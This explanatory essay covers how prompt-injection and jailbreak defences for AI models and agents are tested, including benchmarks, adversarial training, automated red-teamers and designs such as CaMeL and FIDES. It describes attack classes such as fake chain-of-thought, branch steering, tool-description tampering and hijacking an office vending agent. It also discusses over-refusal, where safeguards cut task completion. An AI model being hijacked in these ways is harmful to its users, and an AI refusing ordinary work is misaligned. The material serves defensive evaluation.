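Suppose a company tests its email agent with 100 planted instructions, and ten work. Its engineers read the ten transcripts and find that six of the attacks imitate messages from the company's IT department. They retrain the model on such examples, or make the agent ask before it sends an attachment. Then they repeat the ten successful attacks, rerun the other 90 in case the change introduced a new weakness, and try attacks they didn't use to design the fix. After release, they watch for attacks on real users and add any they find to the next test.

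The retest can easily mislead the company. If each of the 100 attacks has a 10 percent chance of working, about ten will succeed in the first test. If the company reruns only those ten, about one will succeed even if its change to the agent had no effect, and the company might think it had fixed nine weaknesses. To avoid this, it can run every attack several times before and after the change.

Monitoring has a similar problem. If reported incidents fall from 20 a month to 10, the agent may have improved, or attackers may have lost interest. To tell which, the company needs at least a rough idea of how many attacks reached the agent. Still, monitoring is the only step that involves real attackers, who may do things no tester thought of.

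### The MLCommons benchmark

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, turn the cycle into a formal procedure. Their jailbreak benchmark comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared tests, which released it in October 2025 as a draft, version 0.5. The test starts with 1,200 plain requests covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and defamation. A judge model records the share of replies that break no rule. A program then rewrites each request with every jailbreak tactic in the benchmark, and the same judge scores the new replies. The main result is the difference:

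resilience gap = safe share on plain requests − safe share under attack

Across the 39 text models tested, the average share of responses rated safe fell from 79.89 percent to 60.07 percent under attack. All 39 models scored worse, and 35 fell by at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale. MLCommons tested only models with openly published weights and did not name them.

Goel and colleagues designed the benchmark for a management routine called plan-do-check-act and matched it to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. An organisation plans by setting the largest gap it will accept for each hazard. It then adds safeguards, checks them with a follow-up test, and acts on the result, for instance by delaying a release or returning to an earlier version. A model update or a new class of attack starts the cycle again. The organisation also records the version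 of the data, judge and settings behind each result so an auditor can repeat the test.

A system can have a small gap because it does badly even without an attack, so a smaller gap isn't always better. Requests for sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazards, at 6.41 points, but also the lowest safe share under attack, at 52.87 percent. Intellectual property had a gap of 22.26 points and the highest safe share under attack, at 65.87 percent. An organisation that set a target only for the gap would wrongly prioritise intellectual property over sexual content.

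The judge is another weakness. In a trial on attacked prompts, it wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of acceptable replies and missed 17.1 percent of violations. A judge with those error rates should flag at least 29.7 percent of any large set of replies, yet it flagged only about 20 percent of the replies to plain requests. Unless the trial was unrepresentative, the judge must wrongly flag acceptable replies more often when the request contains a jailbreak, which accounts for some of the 19.81 points. Using the formula given earlier to correct the result under attack for the trial's error rates would lower the share of violations from 40 percent to about 19. Goel and colleagues accept that the judge isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark, but consider its signal stable enough to grade models.

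The requests came from a practice set that developers can use, so a developer could also train on them. Version 1.0 will use a hidden set. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons planned to release that version in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge and public leaderboards. In June 2026 MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft, and version 1.0 does not seem to have appeared since. The published results cover a single round of testing, so they show how the cycle should work but not that any model improved.

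### Training on the attacks that work

OpenAI has published better evidence. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini, one of the company's smaller models, to follow an instruction hierarchy that ranks system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and then anything in a tool's output. A model that followed this order perfectly would ignore a command planted in a web page if the command conflicted with what the user wanted.

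Each training task has a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a reply follows it. A second model, without safety training, tries to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It has a limited number of tries, receives the result of each, and then submits one message. GPT-5-Mini answers that message several times and is trained on the program's results. The attacks get harder to resist as training continues, because the attacking model always works against the latest version of GPT-5-Mini.

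After training, the share of replies that followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent on average across 16 benchmarks, so failures fell by almost two thirds, from 15.9 to 5.9 percent. The average depends on which benchmarks are included, because the gains varied a lot between them. The model went from resisting 44 percent of the prompt injections in OpenAI's internal set to resisting all of them, but only improved from 88 to 91 percent on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

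The most convincing result comes from people who could adapt their attacks. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type, to be shared among those who broke it. The workers succeeded in 36.2 percent of their tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model, an average of 52 compared with 33. With about 270 tasks per model, the difference of 24.5 points is roughly seven standard errors. Some tasks shared a worker or a rule, so the true uncertainty is larger, but chance is a very unlikely explanation. Adding a monitor that checked the model's replies lowered the rate to 7.1 percent, but that further drop is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

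The workers attacked the same types of task that the model had trained on, so this shows resistance to new attackers more than to new situations. The model was also still vulnerable. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model specifically against it, the attack success rate started low and then climbed steadily.

The training had a small cost. Scores in science and mathematics barely changed, but the share of chats in which graders preferred the model's answer to that of OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71 to 66 percent. The cost could have been much higher. Guo and colleagues had included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as a failure. They also trained a version without these tasks:

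| Average score | With anti-refusal tasks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Helpfulness in safety-related chats | 77.3% | 61.3% |

A developer who looked only at robustness would have picked the version on the right.

Guo and colleagues also retested some add-on safeguards after training. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction at the end of the prompt had made the original model more robust with little loss of capability. On the trained model, such add-ons reduced capability more and helped less, and some made the model less robust. A retest can therefore show that a safeguard has started to do harm, although Herley is right that no observation can prove one unnecessary.

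### An attacker that improves with the defence

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the same approach on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its automated attacker, together with a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for a valid attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting attacks and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, attacks that used to work stopped earning rewards, which pushed GPT-Red to find new attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of the attacker on each model since GPT-5.3.

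GPT-Red can find weaknesses outside the situations it trained on. In a copy of a published prompt injection contest, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. The announcement doesn't say how many attempts each side had, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in effort. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

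An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought." These attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest direct injection benchmark, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

These figures show that training on an attack makes that attack less effective, which is useful but unsurprising. GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol in the Gray Swan test described earlier is stronger evidence of general improvement, because that test used attacks from public contests. Other changes between the two models may also have helped, so the gain doesn't show how much GPT-Red contributed.

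### More attacks, but a weaker defence

A larger collection of successful attacks doesn't always make better training material. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, by running each against agents built on small open models in 560 simulated tasks. Against the agent built on Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful hijacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39 percent and collected 4,282.

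They then trained copies of the agent on each collection and tested them on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three unfamiliar attack methods. Two of the methods kept adapting for up to about 250 tries per task. The table gives the share of tasks hijacked by whichever method did best. The last column shows results for a third attack program, which He and colleagues designed themselves.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
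|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In the first row, the larger collection gave the weaker defence, with 19 tasks hijacked instead of 11. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore describe tasks already known to be vulnerable, and attacks would probably succeed less often on ordinary tasks.

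He and colleagues think the problem is repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning its reward by reusing the trick on other tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their program satisfied these features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. Training an agent on thousands of rewordings of one trick may teach it to resist that trick but leave it open to others.

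PIPETTE's attack program breaks each successful attack into the strategies it uses, and gives an extra reward for strategies it hasn't found before. It collected 8,299 attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and its attacks produced the strongest defence in all four rows. This suggests that a large collection is not harmful in itself, and the variety of the attacks is a plausible reason why this one worked better. However, the collections also differed in size and sampling, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Training on equal numbers of attacks from each program would be a cleaner test of the effect of variety.

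The evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse than RL-Hammer's is fairly weak. The larger collection did worse in three of the four rows, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. For the Llama model, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those rows provide little evidence about whether more attacks help. The 20-point gap in the first row is just under two standard errors.

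The agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks was also less useful, completing 54.6 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8 percent for the agent trained on PISmith's attacks and 61.9 percent for the untrained model. An agent that gives up more often is harder to hijack, which may account for part of the difference in how often the agents were hijacked.

The complete PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the strongest adaptive attack hijacked 10 percent of the 40 tasks, down from 92.5 percent. That is a large improvement, even though the Wilson interval for the 10 percent figure is 4 to 23 percent. However, the attacks came from a small model that had no information about the defence, and a better-informed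 attacker might do considerably better.

### A newer model that did worse

Progress can also reverse from one release to the next. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of automated jailbreak. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request and keeps developing the most promising. In persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive and gets no feedback. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models found the reply harmful, and a whole tree search counted as one attempt.

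| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that received a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst. Attempts against it succeeded three times as often as attempts against its predecessor. Each model faced 15,652 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference. Fable 5 did best no matter how many judges had to agree that an attempt had succeeded. If one judge was enough, though, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1.

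Part of Fable 5's lead comes from refusing to answer. It returned an empty reply, which can't be harmful, to 44 percent of the attempts. Among attempts that got a non-empty reply, tree search worked about as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lower rate is still valid, because every request in the test was harmful and an empty reply was acceptable. But the test included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5 also refuses legitimate requests more often.

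Refusals don't explain the persuasion results, where the gap between the two Fable models is just as striking among the attempts that got a reply. A change of attacking model might explain some of the gap. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer attacking model, because the old one was no longer the strongest available. Persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacking model rewrites a request, so a model that does this better could have raised the success rate even if Fable 5.1 were no weaker than Fable 5.

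Franco gives several reasons to doubt that the attacker alone explains the results. A stronger attacker should have done better in every category, but tree search's success rate on requests involving child safety fell by about half, from 10.2 percent against Fable 5 to 5.5 percent against Fable 5.1. This is a fair point, though Anthropic may have improved that area enough to outweigh a better attacker. Franco also says the two models tied under tree search once empty replies were excluded, but the study's own figures are 9.74 and 12.07 percent.

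Fable 5.1 is probably more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5, because a new attacker of similar size from the same family is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 33 successes to 597. How much more vulnerable is unclear, and Franco likewise defends the direction of the change but not its exact size. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but nobody has reported doing so.

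### When a lower rate counts as progress

A lower attack success rate is good evidence of progress only if both tests estimate the same quantity, so the goals, success criteria, number of attempts allowed, system settings, attacker and judge must stay the same. Developers can't keep all of these fixed forever, because old attacks stop being informative and better judges become available. When something has to change, they can test both the old and new versions of the system under the new conditions. Similarly, when statistical offices update the basket of goods in a price index, they price the old and new baskets in the same month so that they can link the two series.

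Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lets outsiders follow one measure over time. The company runs its own benchmarks on each new model release and keeps the test items private. By November 2026, the tracker had results for 54 models on jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical weapons. Single attempts succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

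The improvement must also appear on attacks that were not used to produce it. Choosing the version that scores best on a test can give a misleading result, even if no version was trained on that test. Suppose a company compares 20 versions of a filter on the same 200 attacks, and each version has a true attack success rate of 5 percent. If their results vary independently, the best version will typically let through about five attacks, or 2.5 percent. The attack success rate will appear to have halved, but on 200 new attacks the chosen filter would let through about ten.

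New attacks should differ in method as well as wording, as the PIPETTE results suggest. Some should also come from people or programs that adapt to the defence. IH-Challenge meets this condition better than most work of its kind, because paid workers could keep refining their attacks on the finished model.

The difference must also be larger than the uncertainty. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like 27.5 versus 47.5 percent, He and colleagues would have needed about 88 independent tasks per agent instead of 40. More attempts wouldn't help with a comparison like Franco's, where the sampling error is tiny and the main uncertainty comes from the change of attacker.

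Finally, the system has to remain useful. OpenAI makes this point in its GPT-Red announcement, and says the training didn't affect normal capabilities or make the model refuse legitimate requests by default. It gives no figures, so readers can't check how much usefulness changed. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would do well on the first part and badly on the second.

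An agent also has to remain useful during an attack. He and colleagues tested the PromptGuard filter against an attack that hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B in 46 percent of cases. The filter cut this to 0.24 percent, but the agent then completed only 16 percent of its users' tasks, half as many as with no defence. When the filter finds something suspicious, it discards the whole document or email, including the parts the agent needs. The PIPETTE-trained agent was hijacked slightly more often, in 1.43 percent of cases, but completed 58 percent of the tasks. An attacker who only wants to stop an agent with a filter like PromptGuard from working can plant text that looks like an attack, and a test that counts hijackings would record this as a success for the defence.

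## The case against a single security score

A test can meet all of these conditions and still cover only one system, in one setting, against one kind of attack. Buyers would often prefer a single number for how secure a product is. BIML argues in *No Security Meter for AI* (May 2026) that no such number is available. Security expert Bruce Schneier called it a good report in *On AI Security* (2026).

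### BIML's argument

BIML describes security as an emergent property of a whole system, meaning it depends on how the parts work together. Suppose two companies build email agents on the same model. One agent can only save drafts, while the other can send messages to anyone. A benchmark that tests only the model gives both agents the same score, although the second could do far more damage if hijacked.

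BIML also thinks the benchmarks are poor. Publishing a benchmark contaminates it, since developers can then train on it. Most benchmarks also measure narrow performance. BIML cites researchers at UC Berkeley who found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get near-perfect scores without completing any tasks.

The report compares AI security today with software security in 1998. The industry was then preoccupied with buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for and overwrites its memory. It looked for these flaws mainly through penetration testing, where hired attackers probe a finished program from outside. BIML likens prompt injection to buffer overflows and red teaming to penetration testing.

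### From penetration testing to counting activities

Software security then moved to earlier stages of development. Analysts began to read the source code, which can reveal flaws that an outside attacker would need luck to find. They also reviewed designs, because some weaknesses exist before anyone writes code. Finally, the industry began to study how organisations build secure software.

The best-known result is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which began in 2008 with interviews of nine executives. *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*, by McGraw, Migues and West, uses data from 120 firms. Interviewers record which of 116 activities each firm carries out, such as reviewing code or training developers, but don't score its products. The firm can then compare its scorecard with what others do. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) covers 111 organisations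 and 128 activities.

BIML thinks a similar approach will probably work for AI, though it still wouldn't produce a security meter. In the meantime, it recommends good assurance processes and cleaning up "WHAT piles", which seems to mean training data. McGraw (2022) explains in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* that an ordinary program specifies how to do a task, such as recognizing a triangle by looking for three intersecting lines, while a machine learning developer supplies several triangles and hopes the model learns to recognize them.

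It is much less clear that good process leads to fewer breaches. McGraw and colleagues report that participating firms measurably improve their security programmes over time, but this doesn't show that the firms suffer fewer successful attacks. They say their only goal is to "observe and report". According to Black Duck, each activity is in the model because multiple organisations do it, which shows that it is common, not that it works. To find out whether the activities prevent breaches, researchers would have to compare breaches at firms with high and low scores, allowing for how often each firm is attacked. A large bank with an excellent programme could still suffer more breaches than a small shop because more criminals target the bank.

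The broader history is mixed too. Thomas was one of seven hackers who warned the US Senate about internet security in 1998. *28 Years Later* (Thomas, 2026), a post on the blog of the security vendor Semgrep, says companies still write vulnerable code and patch it afterwards. Security might have been worse without the new processes, but a list of activities can't show that. McGraw also cofounded BIML, so its preference for process over benchmarks is partly a preference for an approach he helped create.

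### Where the argument holds

BIML's case against a single score is strong. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, tested agents built on two OpenAI models, without added defences, on four sets of indirect prompt injections. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must plan as it goes, Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten professional roles, and an automated red-teamer wrote the attacks in DTap. The table gives the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal was achieved:

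| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 43.2% |
| DTap, travel tasks | 50.8% | 53.3% |

The rates average 53 percent for GPT-4.1 and 24 percent for GPT-5.4 across all four benchmarks, so the newer model looks about twice as secure. An index built only from the first two benchmarks would make the newer model look almost invulnerable, and one built only from the other two would show the models tied. All of these averages are correct, but the result depends on which benchmarks the compiler includes, and a buyer who sees only the index can't correct for that choice.

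A low attack success rate can also be worthless. Tool Filter is a defence that limits the agent to tools chosen before it reads anything untrusted. On AgentDyn, it reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the agent completed no tasks, with or without an attack.

But BIML goes too far when it says that benchmarks don't work. If two versions of an agent face the same attacks under the same conditions, the difference between their rates is useful information about how they handle those attacks, even if it can't be turned into a general measure of security. Contamination is also mostly a problem for good results. A system that does badly even on a public test has a real weakness, as GPT-5.4 does with its 43 percent on ASB.

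### Limiting the damage

An owner can also reduce the harm that a successful attack does. The expected loss over some period is

expected loss = attempts × success probability × harm per success

Attack success rates concern only the middle term.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agent pays invoices. In a year it reads 2,000 invoices with planted instructions, each of which has a 1 percent chance of hijacking it, and a hijacked agent sends the attacker $15,000. The expected loss is 2,000 × 0.01 × $15,000, or $300,000. The company could switch to a model that attackers hijack only a quarter as often. Or it could keep the model and have the payment software block the agent from sending more than $1,000 in total for any one invoice:

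| Expected loss per year | 1% success rate | 0.25% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No limit ($15,000 per success) | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| $1,000 limit | $20,000 | $5,000 |

The limit helps more than the better model here, although the attack success rate is still 1 percent. Staff must now handle larger payments themselves. If there are 3,000 of these a year and each takes $3 of staff time, the limit costs $9,000 a year, which is well worth paying in this example.

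The limit also protects the company if its estimate of the success rate is far too low. If someone found an attack that worked every time, the loss would be $30 million without the limit and $2 million with it. The company can set the limit itself and check that the software enforces it, whereas testers have to estimate the success rate.

If the limit applied to each payment instead of the total, a hijacked agent could make 15 payments of $1,000. Du and colleagues give the example of an attacker who induces an agent to restart a service repeatedly, so that restarts which are each permitted together keep the service offline. Their defence, RATION, therefore tracks totals as well as single actions. On AgentDyn, rules for single actions drawn from the user's request, such as who may receive an email, cut the attack success rate from 53.7 to 22.4 percent. Adding limits on totals cut it to 9.1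 percent. RATION also has softer thresholds based on how many actions similar tasks took in the past. When an agent crosses one, the software prompts it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half, so these thresholds don't firmly cap the damage.

Asking a person to approve large payments is weaker than blocking them. In the experiment described earlier, only 13.6 percent of testers refused a clearly dangerous request. If the company's staff were equally careless, attackers could ask for the full $15,000 and the expected loss would be about $259,000, most of the loss expected without a limit. Staff would need to check something the agent can't influence, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number they already have.

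Faster recovery also reduces the harm from each successful attack. Vassilev told Goldman that companies should prioritise limiting the impact of exploits and recovering quickly from them. Neither approach helps much with jailbreaks for dangerous information. Once a model has explained how to make a weapon, the harm happens outside the system, where its owner can't limit it by restricting permissions.

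### The UK's advice on prompt injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to plan for attacks that succeed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, explains why. SQL is a language for querying databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a web form, and a badly written site runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command separately from the user's text so that the database never treats the text as a command.

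Language models have no equivalent, because they process instructions and data as one stream of text. Training a model to prioritize its instructions, or marking which text is data, makes attacks harder but doesn't create a firm boundary. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was. This view fits the earlier arguments against perfect guardrails, but it is based on how the models work rather than on a theorem.

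He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that has certain powers and is tricked into using them for someone who doesn't. His main recommendations follow from treating this confusion as permanent:

- Assume that an attacker who hijacks the model can do the worst its tools allow.
- Constrain its actions with ordinary software that doesn't rely on a language model.
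- While the model is processing someone's text, give it no more privileges than that person should have. An agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't have access to tools that the stranger couldn't be trusted with.
- Log what the model does and investigate failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.
- If the remaining risk is unacceptable, consider not using a language model for the task.

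He also warns against filters that block known phrases and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

This is sensible advice, and most of it doesn't depend on knowing the attack success rate. The first recommendation gives owners a way to estimate the harm per success, and monitoring can cut off an attacker's attempts. The privilege rule can block useful tasks, though. People often want an agent to read a stranger's email so that it can do something the stranger couldn't, such as adding a meeting to the user's calendar.

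### Designs with narrow guarantees

Some designs try to keep such agents useful while guaranteeing that planted text can't change certain things. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate how it works with a request to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and send him a note about a meeting:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the messages, and writes a short program. The program fetches the messages, extracts the address and sends the note.
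2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against the owner's policies and allows or blocks the call.

A planted instruction to delete Bob's files has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model that reads the instruction has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The guarantee holds even if the planted text completely fools the quarantined model.

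The guarantee doesn't cover the data that moves through the plan. A malicious message could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the agent would send the note there. The policies in step 4 are meant to prevent this, for example by forbidding the agent to send anything to an address from an untrusted source. But if Bob's real address also came from an untrusted message, that policy would block the legitimate note.

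CaMeL also depends on the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools being trustworthy, and on the owner writing the right policies. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that these policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "resolve every incident ticket before you finish". Their extension checks the whole plan against such rules before running it, but may reject some safe plans.

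Defenses can sharply reduce how many tasks an agent completes. With GPT-4.1, Du and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 62.5 to 0.2 percent, but also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 86.0 to 42.5 percent. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to adjust its plan to what it finds, it completed no tasks with CaMeL and 68.3 percent with no defense. On DTap, they tested an approximation of CaMeL and attacks still succeeded 28.4 percent of the time, so that result shows little about the original design.

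*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Du and colleagues were presenting a rival defence, and their result may partly reflect the model they chose. The loss in performance certainly depends on the model and the task. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a similar design retained up to 57 percent of the performance of larger models. The paper also describes an attack called branch steering. If a legitimate plan has different branches for different situations, an attacker can fake the situation that leads to the branch they want.

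*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible approach, Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. The model can plan as it goes, but FIDES hides untrusted text behind a variable name that the model can pass on without reading the text. If the model does read the text, the software blocks consequential actions that rely on it. A quarantined model can also answer a narrow question about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker only one bit of influence, so a policy can reasonably allow the agent to act on it.

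Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With policies, none did against either that agent or FIDES, once they had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The share of tasks completed without an attack was:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
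| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers part of the task completion lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies allow most actions anyway and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Better models may therefore reduce the loss further, but some of it is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid when the file is untrusted.

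FIDES guarantees that confidential data won't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it, if the labels are correct. It doesn't cover what an attacker might infer from the order or timing of the agent's actions. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent's work is correct. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of them could contain instructions that make the summary empty, and FIDES would deliver the empty summary without breaking any policy.

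Attackers can also target the assumptions behind a security guarantee. RATION's threat model assumes that the descriptions telling an agent what each tool does are trustworthy. When Du and colleagues used a search program to adapt attacks to RATION on telecom tasks, 15.7 percent succeeded, compared with 6.4 percent of fixed attacks. Most of the successful adaptive attacks exploited the tool descriptions. Restoring trusted descriptions before each run lowered the adaptive attacks' success rate to 1.2 percent. A guarantee is therefore easier to evaluate if its designers list everything it relies on, because testers can then attack each item.

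### What buyers and regulators can compare

The best reply to BIML is that people have to choose between systems anyway. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* says that MLCommons benchmarks inform purchasers and support standards organisations, governments and policymakers. A hospital that must pick an AI assistant this month can't wait for a perfect measure, and without published results it would have to rely on sellers' claims. Process evidence wouldn't help it much, because BSIMM keeps individual firms' scorecards confidential. Limiting the damage a system can do doesn't settle the choice either if the hospital could apply the same limits to every product.

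This is a good argument for publishing comparable results, but a weaker one for combining them. CalypsoAI, a security company now part of F5, ranks models by a single vulnerability index. Such a ranking can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but the buyer shouldn't rely on it for the final choice. As the GPT-5.4 results show, a model can be nearly immune to one set of attacks and fail against another almost half the time.

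A buyer can use separate figures instead. The company with the invoice agent would want to know how often planted text in documents hijacks each product, how many ordinary tasks the product completes with its safeguards on, and which payment limits its software can enforce. It could ignore results for jailbreaks about chemical weapons, which might matter a great deal to a regulator. The company doesn't need an index if one product is better on every figure it cares about. Otherwise, it has to decide how much usefulness to give up for security, and an index would fix that trade-off in advance.

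Regulators need rules that apply to many different buyers, so they can't tailor the comparison to each one. They could set a minimum standard on each of several tests and require hard limits on the most dangerous actions. A product couldn't then make up for failing one test by doing well on another. Regulators would also have to keep the test items private and replace them regularly.
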